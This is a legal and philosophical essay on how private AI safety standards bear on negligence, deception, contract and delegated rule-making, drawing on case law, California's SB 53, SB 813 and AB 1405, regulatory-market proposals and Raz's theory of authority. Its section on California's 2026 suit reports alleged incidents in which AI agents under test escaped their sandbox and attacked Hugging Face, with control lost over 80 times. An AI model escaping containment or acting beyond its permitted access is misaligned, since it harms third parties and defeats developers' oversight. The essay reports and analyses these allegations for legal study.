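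States differ on what a company may prove by showing that it followed industry standards or custom. The Supreme Court of California decided in 2018 that industry custom could help show that Toyota had acted reasonably. Pennsylvania does not let manufacturers use industry standards as a defence in strict liability cases, where the issue is whether the product was defective, not whether its maker was careful.

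Marchant wants courts to give makers of self-driving cars more protection from lawsuits when they follow industry safety standards. Industry experts helped write several such standards, but no manufacturer has publicly committed to any of them, and he thinks more protection would give them a reason to. Following a standard already gives strong protection against punitive damages, which courts award for reckless conduct in addition to compensation. The proposal would also let companies help write the standards they later use in their defence. A lawyer for injured plaintiffs complained in 1965 that industry codes were a compromise between safe and unsafe practice. Partial protection meets some of this complaint, because the plaintiff can still try to convince the jury that the standard was too lax.

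There is a good reason to treat departures as more telling than compliance. Companies that write a rule for themselves and have to pay for following it are unlikely to make it much too strict, but they may well make it too lenient. (An established firm might favour an expensive rule in order to burden small competitors, so the point is not a universal one.)

### Why doctors set their own standard

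Medicine has traditionally been the main exception to Hand's view of custom. Doctors who did what competent colleagues would have done were not negligent, even if a jury thought another treatment was wiser. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion considered proper.

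Judges deferred to medical custom for several reasons. Jurors cannot easily assess a treatment, and the only patients they see in court are those who fared badly. Many correct treatments are dangerous. The medical profession also trains and disciplines doctors and expects them to put patients first, so their customs are more likely than a tug owner's to protect the person at risk.

The deference has limits even in medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye specialists liable for not giving a patient a simple glaucoma test. Specialists did not routinely test people under 40, and the patient was in her early thirties when the test might have saved much of her sight. The judges quoted Hand's opinion on the tugs.

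AI developers, like doctors, have knowledge that jurors lack, but the two groups have little else in common. Developers need no licence, and no professional body can strike off an engineer for releasing a dangerous model. Patients accept risky treatment because they hope to gain from it, but most of the people a model could endanger never agreed to the risk. The industry's customs are also only a few years old.

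The tug cases are therefore the better model for AI. Expert witnesses can explain a technical precaution to a jury, as they do when a bridge collapses. Courts could still borrow one safeguard from medical cases and judge a developer only by what specialists knew on the day of the release. Courts also generally don't let plaintiffs prove carelessness from repairs that a company made after an accident, since that would discourage repairs. By the same reasoning, a safety framework that a company tightens after an attack is poor evidence that its earlier precautions were careless.

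### When a safety promise misleads people

A negligence case depends partly on whether control C was worth having, but that hardly matters in a deception case. A false "made in Italy" label on a jacket misleads buyers even if the jacket is as warm as an Italian one. Likewise, a developer that falsely claims to run control C on all its models may have broken the law even if the control is useless.

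In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

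Private plaintiffs cannot sue under section 5. The commission usually obtains an order rather than a fine for a first violation, but a company that breaks the order can face large penalties. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order.

Under deception law, promises about the future are harder to challenge than false statements about the present. A developer that sincerely promises to hold back dangerous models, and later publicly withdraws the promise, has not lied. A developer does mislead people if it never meant to keep the promise, or if it quietly abandons the promise but leaves the sample clause on its website. The law therefore requires companies to be honest about their standards but lets them lower those standards openly.

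A law about misleading customers also does little about Birch, whose vague promise is very hard to prove false. The law may overlook the people in most danger too, because the hospital whose computers fail may never have read any developer's promises.

California's Unfair Competition Law reaches further, covering business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Under the "unlawful" part, the state can treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. "Fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, which is easier to prove than ordinary fraud. The attorney general can sue even if nobody has lost money, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property.

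California applied consumer protection law to AI before SB 53. In *Attorney General Bonta*, the California Attorney General's Office pointed to its January 2025 advisories, which told AI companies that they already had duties under that law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. No court has ruled on the state's allegations about OpenAI's responsibility.

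The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The core of the deception claim is that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by allowing its agents to enter other people's systems without permission.

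The second claim is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison much like Hand's. American courts disagree about how far nuisance law applies to businesses. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021.

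Breaking an internal policy is not generally illegal in itself, so the state has to connect the alleged breach to one of these claims. For deception, it could argue that OpenAI called its testing tightly controlled while staff were ignoring the rules meant to control it. That argument works even if the public never saw the rules. For nuisance, the state could use the policies as evidence that OpenAI knew which precautions the danger required.

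Private plaintiffs use companies' procedures in a similar way. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. This allegation is also untested, and even if true, it only suggests haste. The plaintiff would still have to show that proper testing would have prevented his injury.

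OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

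If every laboratory struggles to contain its models, that may show containment is difficult, and a court could consider this when deciding what OpenAI should have done. But that difficulty does not excuse a false assurance, because a company that cannot reliably contain its models can say so.

The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. A court order may matter more to OpenAI than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging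 Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.

These general laws could reach an incident that reportedly fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty requires serious harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even if the duty had applied, the report would have gone to a state office, not the public. The reporting duty is separate from the duty to follow a published framework, so this gap does not settle whether OpenAI followed its own.

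Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter later that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. In its complaint, for example, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

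### Contracts, public buyers and insurers

A customer that wants more than honest advertising can write the sample clause into a contract and then sue for breach without proving that control C was worth its cost. The hospital and its patients normally cannot sue for breach, because the developer promised them nothing.

A state can also obtain promises by negotiation. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions from OpenAI over its corporate restructuring, including that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If that description is right, OpenAI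 cannot abolish the committee just by editing its own framework.

Governments are also large customers and can refuse to buy from a developer that does not accept their safety terms. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly lies about meeting such terms may owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements.

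An insurer could make control C a condition of cover, and the developer would lose its cover if it left the control out. False answers on an application can also put cover at risk. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy against cyberattacks, alleging that the customer had misstated how it protected its log-ins. Insurers may be stricter than courts because they pay for accidents, but they have less reason to worry about losses that their policies exclude.

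### A source of a duty or evidence of one

Deleting the sample clause helps show what part it plays in a case. Under SB 53, a developer could probably avoid being bound by the clause by deleting it the day before a release. The table shows how the same deletion would work under other laws.

| Ground of the claim | Part the clause plays | Effect of openly deleting it the day before release |
|---|---|---|
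| Negligence | Evidence of what reasonable care requires | The duty stays the same, and the old clause may show that the developer knew about control C. |
| Deception | A statement that may be false | The developer no longer misleads people about the new model, but it may still answer for what it told them earlier. |
| Contract | Source of a duty to the customer | The duty remains unless the contract lets the developer change it or the customer agrees. |

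In negligence, the duty of care does not come from a clause in a private standard, so it survives without the clause. The clause also loses its force if it turns out to be wrong. If an expert convinces the jury that a control in the standard does nothing, the developer is not negligent for leaving it out, whereas a statute that required the control would still apply. A jury may trust an ISO standard without understanding every line because the committee that wrote it probably knows the subject, but that trust should give way once someone shows that the committee made a mistake.

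Judges can also use private texts that they don't have to follow. In a note to *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguished such sources from those that judges must follow, such as statutes. For example, an English judge who finds no statute or precedent on a point may rely on a respected writer on Roman law. No rule requires this, but other judges accept it as a proper reason for a decision. Hart suggested calling such writings "permissive" sources, to separate them from books that merely happened to influence the judge.

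When a judge has to settle a point of law, a private safety standard could be a permissive source, meaning one the judge may use but is free to ignore. Suppose no court has yet decided whether developers owe a duty of care to strangers whom criminals attack using the developers' models. The judge might cite the Seoul commitments as a reason to recognise that duty. The judge would then be using a private text to decide what the law should be, whereas a jury that reads the sample clause to find out whether control C was practical is answering a question of fact.

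In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man who sued in Hawaii says he asked the court to make OpenAI restore an earlier commitment to spend 20 per cent of its resources on alignment and safety research. He argues that he only wants the company to follow standards it has publicly endorsed. But American judges do not treat endorsement alone as creating a legal duty, so he would also need to show something like a contract, a deception or a failure to take reasonable care.

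A court decision can turn the wording of a private standard into law. If a state's highest court ruled that releasing a model at level H without control C is always negligent, lower courts would have to follow the ruling. The ruling's authority would come from the court, so a standards body could not change it by later replacing control C with something better.

Judges have reason to be wary of such rulings. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who could not see whether a train was coming might have to get out and look before crossing the track. Seven years later it limited the rule, because a driver who gets out to look may be no safer, since a train can arrive while he walks back to his car.

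## Giving private bodies the power to make rules

A city that adopts a building code chooses a specific text, but a legislature can instead choose a rule-maker and let it write the text. Lawyers call this delegation, meaning a legal grant of power to make rules that bind other people. American stockbrokers, for example, have to follow the rules of a private body called FINRA, including rules nobody had thought of when Congress passed the underlying law in 1938. California took a cautious step towards delegation for AI in September 2026, and some scholars want to go much further.

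### Choosing a text or a rule-maker

Suppose a legislature copies the sample clause into a statute. Developers must then install control C because the legislators chose it. Suppose instead that the legislature gives a standards body the power to decide which safeguards a model at capability level H needs, and the body chooses control C. Developers have the same duty, but only because the body had the power to impose it. If the body chooses a different control next year, the duty changes too, as it does when a statute adopts a standard's later editions in advance.

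Delegation gives a developer another way to challenge a rule, by arguing that the delegate exceeded its powers. For example, a body with the power to choose safeguards could not fix the price of a chatbot subscription, and developers could ignore any price it set.

Hobbes thought a sovereign could delegate authority. In chapter 23 of *Leviathan* he describes public ministers, such as provincial governors, whom the sovereign employs and authorises to represent the state in some business. People must obey a governor because they are already obliged to obey the sovereign who appointed him, and his authority extends only as far as his commission. On this account, a private committee could command developers if the sovereign had authorised it to. But Hobbes thought some powers were too important to give away. In chapter 18 he lets the sovereign transfer the right to coin money but not control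 of the army, since a ruler without soldiers cannot enforce the law.

Hart would explain the committee's authority by a power-conferring rule, which determines who can make rules, on which subjects and by what procedure. The law behind Oxfordshire's by-laws did this for the county council. A delegate who exceeds the power conferred fails to make a valid rule but, unlike someone who breaks a criminal law, commits no offence. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that debates about AI have largely overlooked laws of this kind, which set up the institutions and processes that produce rules.

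How much power a legislature may delegate depends on the legal system. American courts have ruled several times on delegation to private bodies.

### From coal mines to racehorses

In 1935 Congress passed a law to stabilise the coal industry. It let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half their miners. The limits then applied to every producer that had accepted the industry's code, and those that refused the code paid a heavy tax. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The Court reasoned that officials are presumably disinterested, but the large producers might have interests opposed to those of the small ones. A law that imposed the sample clause on every developer as soon as companies with two-thirds of the market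 had agreed to it would have the same fault.

Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority and supervision, so the power to make law stayed with the commission.

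Many recent arguments have been about horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve each rule if it was consistent with the statute. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this unconstitutional because the commission could not question the Authority's policy choices or rewrite its rules. Congress responded within weeks by letting the commission change the rules as it saw fit.

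The appeals courts then disagreed about whether the change was enough. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023, finding it sufficient that the commission could control enforcement by making rules about it and could review the penalties afterwards. The Eighth Circuit took a similar view in 2024. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking procedure that year, but objected that the Authority could still investigate people and sue them without the commission's supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the conflicting rulings and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of a case it had just decided, without indicating which side was right.

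That case was *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, including in rural areas and schools. A private non-profit estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. Critics complained that the commission almost always accepted the estimates, which took effect if the commission did nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the system by six votes to three. It held that the non-profit only advised the commission, which could revise the figures and made the final decision. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted whether the Constitution contains an independent rule against delegating to private bodies.

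These cases suggest a working test with three parts:

- Does a public body approve the private body's rules before they bind anyone?
- Can it revise them?
- Does it supervise how the private body applies them?

The Supreme Court has not stated the test in these words, and the horse-racing cases show that judges can disagree about the third part. The FCC case suggests that officials' power to change a private proposal matters more than how often they use it. The test applies mainly to Congress, because state legislatures are bound by their own constitutions. But *Carter* relied partly on the right to due process, which also limits the states.

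### How FINRA makes a rule

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, does well on the first two parts of the test. It is a private non-profit that brokers pay for, and most firms that deal in securities with the public have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. A typical new rule goes through these steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft the rule, often after consulting brokers and the public, and its board approves the draft.
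2. FINRA files the proposal with the SEC and explains how it fits the federal securities laws.
3. The SEC publishes the proposal, and anyone may comment.
4. Within 45 days of publication, which it can extend to 90, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens proceedings to decide whether to reject it. With such proceedings the whole process can take 240 days.
5. If the SEC approves, brokers have to follow the rule. The SEC can later add to it, delete parts of it or abolish it.

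Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. A proposal also counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline.

An AI regulator on this model would make the sample clause much harder to weaken. A company covered by California's SB 53 can probably delete the clause the day before a release. If the clause were a rule of an AI version of FINRA, no developer could delete it, and the regulator would have to file and explain any change, then wait for a federal agency's decision. This process would also delay improvements. If researchers found in March that control C was useless, developers might still be required to install it in October.

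FINRA has had more trouble with the third part of the test. Brokers it fines or expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, but expulsion may put a firm out of business long before the appeal is over. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, but in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

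### Whether the Meroni doctrine covers standards bodies

The European Union's limits on delegation come from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), a dispute about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme to even out the price of scrap and work out how much each steelmaker owed. The Court of Justice annulled a demand that an Italian steel company pay. It held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria, and not a discretion wide enough to make economic policy.

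The court has since been less strict with the EU's own agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator restrict short selling in emergencies, because legislators had set conditions for using the power. That ruling offers limited help to private bodies, since the regulator is a public authority.

The European organisations that write harmonised standards can argue that *Meroni* does not apply to them, because their standards are voluntary and carry no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to them. On this view, the Commission decides on what the organisations propose, much as in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

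The opposing argument is that the law is vague and leaves standards committees to decide what it means. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", so a committee writing a standard for this has to decide what is acceptable. That looks more like policy than measuring the sulphur in crushed stone. Following the standard may also be the only affordable way for a small company to show compliance. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, or publish it with restrictions, but it cannot rewrite the standard. If suitable standards are missing, the AI Act lets it write its own "common specifications".

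The Court of Justice held in the Irish building case that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, but it did not settle whether *Meroni* forbids the present system. The ruling helps both sides, because it gives the standard more legal weight but justifies this partly by the Commission's control over it. The safest reading is that *Meroni* allows the system as long as the Commission actually examines each standard before publishing its reference. The Commission would be much more exposed to a challenge if it published every reference without reading the standard.

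### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on private organisations that examine AI systems. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that no senator voted against the final version of SB 813.

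The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A verifier can therefore choose its own methods, and the agency judges whether it is fit to use them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance over a conflict of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Each verifier will report on its standards and methods every year to the agency and the legislature.

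Companies can hire a verifier to assess their models but don't have to, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited the system in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

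Suppose a verifier expects control C for every model at capability level H. Alder hires the verifier, has the control and passes. Birch lacks the control and hires nobody, which SB 813 allows. If a hospital patient sues Alder after an attack, the jury may hear about the audit and still decide that Alder was careless. SB 813's wording refers to whether an audit took place but not to what the auditor found, so a judge may have to decide how much weight to give an audit that a developer failed.

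The duty in AB 1405 falls on auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the same agency. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the company has followed its own internal safety standards, so far as the audit extends to them. An auditor could therefore report that Alder had released a model without control C, in breach of its published framework. But the auditor must give the report to Alder, and the law doesn't require anyone to send a copy to the attorney general. The finding is an expert's opinion, which a court may reject.

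The agency supervises auditors mostly by responding to complaints. It may investigate, and after notice and a chance to fix the problem, it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants answer to California's accountancy board instead. Auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule.

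One provision of AB 1405 comes closer to delegation, because it requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. If the main standards bodies changed how auditors should test a safeguard, the auditors' legal duty could change without an official approving the new method. The standards bodies' power is small, because it applies only to auditors and the agency can add its own professional standards.

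Under the working test, SB 813 raises very little constitutional difficulty because verifiers make no rules that others must follow. The bill was originally much stronger. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the March 2025 draft as giving "civil immunity" for harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. A later draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care, though an injured person could try to rebut this. Legislators removed the presumption in January 2026. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they also considered and dropped a plan for a state commission to write minimum and advanced audit standards.

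Both laws may matter more once other laws require audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California had only begun to build the infrastructure for such requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Two proposals for licensed private regulators

The early drafts of SB 813 resemble a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy researcher. This is probably not a coincidence, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. He drew on an older idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

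Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical ability to write good AI rules quickly, while industry bodies have the ability but do not answer to voters. They propose that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to choose the methods. Every company in the field would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could switch between them.

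The original version of the proposal, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), has more detail on enforcement. Private regulators could impose fines, demand audits and revoke a company's licence to operate. They would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each would lose its own licence if it missed the government's targets. One regulator might therefore require control C from the sample clause while another required a different control, as long as both met the safety targets.

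The system is easier to imagine for cars than for the most dangerous AI models, because cars have enough accidents for a government to compare regulators' safety records. If a catastrophe is likely only once in several decades, a careless regulator and a careful one may both have perfect records for years. Clark and Hadfield suggest that governments could stress-test a regulator's work, for example by trying to hack the drones it oversees. That would help with some AI risks, but the government would then need much of the expertise it wanted private regulators to supply.

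*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined and met the standards would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) when other people misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could not have relied on it after agents that had escaped from its own tests attacked Hugging Face.

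The two proposals do not fit the American test as well as FINRA does:

| Private body | Who is affected without having agreed? | Does a public body approve its rules? | Can a public body revise them? | Who supervises it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers, who mostly have to join | Yes, apart from some routine changes | Yes | The SEC |
| Verifier under SB 813 | Nobody | No, but the agency considers its methods when it applies | No | The Government Operations Agency |
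| Regulator in Hadfield and Clark | Every company in the field | No, the government sets outcomes | Only by changing the outcomes | The licensing government |
| Regulator in Ball | People who lose a claim for damages | No, the commission licenses the body | No | The licensing commission |

Under the first proposal, a company would have to have a regulator but could choose which one. That regulator could impose control C without any official approving the rule, which is close to what the Fifth Circuit objected to in the first horse-racing law. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting an agency review and rewrite the private rules, but each review would take time, and speed is the main reason for using private regulators.

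Ball avoids this problem for developers, who join by choice, but not for the patient in the hospital, who does not. If criminals misused a certified model to shut down the hospital's computers, she would lose a negligence claim because a private body had certified the developer. That body would also write the condition the developer had to meet, and Ball would deny the commission broad powers to make rules. If the legislature had set the condition, a defender could fairly say that the legislature itself had limited her claim and left the private body only to check whether the developer met it.

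### Capture, lost claims and lax certifiers

All such schemes risk capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The risk is greater if those companies also choose and pay the regulator. Clark and Hadfield discuss two bad precedents. Credit rating agencies gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. For decades, issuers had paid for the ratings and the US government had relied on them with very little supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety work on its aircraft before two 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing this kind of work for a manufacturer, and reviewed nine of them in a year.

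They reply that industries capture government regulators too, and that Boeing's staff, unlike a licensed regulator, worked for the company they were checking. Supervision would also be easier, because a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report rivals who cheated. The legal profession in England and Wales is a more encouraging example. Since an Act of 2007, a public board has approved and overseen the bodies that regulate lawyers, and the solicitors' professional society had to move its regulatory work to a separate organisation. Ball suggests further protections, such as requiring a regulator's staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them may come from the industry.

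These replies are weaker for the most advanced AI, because only a few companies build it. A government that can watch ten regulators could watch six developers directly. If three regulators shared those six developers equally, each would have only two clients and a strong reason to keep both happy. Clark and Hadfield concede that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies in a field. Their proposal is more promising for industries that use AI, such as banking, where a regulator could survive losing a client.

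The objection about lost claims applies mainly to Ball. He answers that providers of basic technologies have rarely had to pay for their customers' crimes; nobody can sue the telephone company because a fraudster used the phone. He also thinks juries without expertise would set safety standards by accident, one lawsuit at a time. The telephone comparison is only partly convincing, because his own list of useful safeguards includes monitoring model use to detect illicit requests. A developer that can do this has more control over misuse than a telephone company has over its callers.

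He adds that only about half the money in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his outline does not include one. He does offer two compromises that would leave the patient better off. The protection could end above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or it could become a presumption of reasonable care that she could rebut. With either change, some developers might not join.

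Competition might also reward the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball proposes that if a lax regulator loses its licence, all the developers it certified should immediately lose their protection, even those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid regulators known for leniency.

The credit rating agencies show how this threat could fail. American regulators had built ratings into so many financial rules that they could not easily stop using an agency. Clark and Hadfield conclude that a government designing a regulatory market must make sure it could carry out a threat to penalise a failing regulator. If one body had certified most of the AI industry, a commission would hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all those developers to lawsuits on the same day. The commission could give developers six months to find another regulator.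 That would make it easier to revoke the licence, but it would also give developers less reason to avoid a lax regulator.

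## When a private rule-maker deserves obedience

A legislature can give a private body the power to make rules even if the body doesn't deserve it. A statute gave large coal producers this power in 1935, but small producers had good reason to suspect that the large ones would write rules that favored themselves. A body with no legal power can also know far more than the people it addresses. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), tried to explain when people have good reason to accept someone else's decision in place of their own.

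### Raz's arbitrator

Raz's main example is a dispute that two people refer to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision gives them a reason to act because the arbitrator made it, which is the kind of content-independent reason Hart found in commands. But the decision should also be based on reasons the two people already had, such as who promised what and who suffered a loss, so an arbitrator who tosses a coin has not done the job. Raz thought that any authority's directives should likewise rest mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who have to follow them.

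Suppose one of the two had complained about a late delivery, and the arbitrator ruled against her. If she then weighs the lateness against the ruling, she counts the lateness twice, because the arbitrator already considered it. She also reopens the dispute that the arbitrator was supposed to settle. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's view that a decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

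Raz argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people are likely to act better on the reasons that apply to them if they follow its directives than if they judge for themselves. He called this the normal justification thesis. Such reasons can apply to people whatever they want. A developer, for example, has a reason not to endanger strangers even if it doesn't care about them. Raz named his theory the "service conception" because it holds that an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do.

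In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) also held that authority is legitimate only when getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than her clients would, but she has no authority to order them to marry.

### An engineer who disagrees

Suppose a company's safety committee decides that a model has reached capability level H, so the sample clause requires the model to stay in the laboratory until control C is in place. An engineer who worked on the model thinks the committee is wrong. Her employment contract requires her to obey anyway, and she may also have reason to trust the committee's judgement over her own.

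In 100 such decisions, the engineer might get 20 wrong and the committee 8, including 2 that both get wrong. They would disagree 24 times, and the committee would be right in 18 of those cases. The engineer would make 20 mistakes if she overruled the committee whenever they disagreed, but only 8 if she always followed it. The committee might do better because it sees threat reports that she doesn't, and because it has not spent a year working towards the launch.

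She could instead treat the committee's decision as strong evidence and overrule it only when she feels especially sure. That would help if her confidence were reliable. She might almost always be right about software she built herself, for instance, and Raz could accept that the committee has no authority over her on that software. But if she feels just as sure when she is wrong, overruling the committee will only bring back her own mistakes.

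Accepting an authority does not require ignoring its obvious errors. Raz used a long sum to show that an obvious error need not be a large one. The total may be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they add the numbers again. But if only one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that it is wrong, even if the error is tiny. Similarly, if a committee approved a model on the assumption that a control was on, an engineer who sees that the control is off can refuse to release the model without redoing the committee's work.

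She may also have her own reasons for wanting the control. *The Service Conception*, an article on Raz's theory, notes his clarification that a directive displaces only reasons for doing something other than what it requires, so people can still act on reasons that favour the required action.

### A rival that knows just as much

A rival with equally good experts has much less reason to defer to the committee's expertise. Raz accepted that a body can have authority over some people and not others; for example, a government's authority over drug safety may not extend to an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, a laboratory could know more than anyone else about cyberattacks but need outside help to recognise a model that is dangerous in biology.

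Even a rival laboratory that knows as much as the committee may need someone to coordinate it with the others. Suppose six laboratories want to warn each other about attacks on their models, and each has designed its own report form. Almost any form would do if everyone used it. When an industry forum chooses one, all six have a reason to adopt it, including the laboratory whose own form was slightly better. They have the same reason to adopt a common way to measure capability level H.

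Control C is harder to coordinate on because installing it takes time and reduces sales. Alder, the developer with the strict framework, may believe that both it and its rival Birch should delay release. But if Birch releases a similar model at once, criminals can use that one, and Alder's delay protects few people. A rule that both companies follow would make waiting worthwhile.

A forum can provide this benefit only if developers follow its rules. Raz recognised that an authority usually needs effective power to coordinate people. So compliance can be part of what makes a rule-maker worth obeying, although a rule can be effective without being legitimate. Each developer that adopts the sample clause gives the others more reason to follow it. But if Alder's model would help attackers in a way no other model could, Alder should wait regardless of what Birch does.

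### Advice from someone who knows better

The title of Himma's article states a common objection to Raz, that being smarter than other people does not give anyone a right to tell them what to do. The forecaster who predicted the gale of 1928 knew more than the tug masters who lost barges in it. They should have listened to the forecaster, but they did not disobey him by sailing on.

Raz's arbitrator example partly obscures this problem because the two people agreed to accept the decision. Suppose instead that they quarrel in a café, and a stranger at the next table announces who should pay. Even if the stranger is a better judge than any arbitrator, so that the two people would be sensible to take the advice, it is hard to see why they would owe the stranger obedience.

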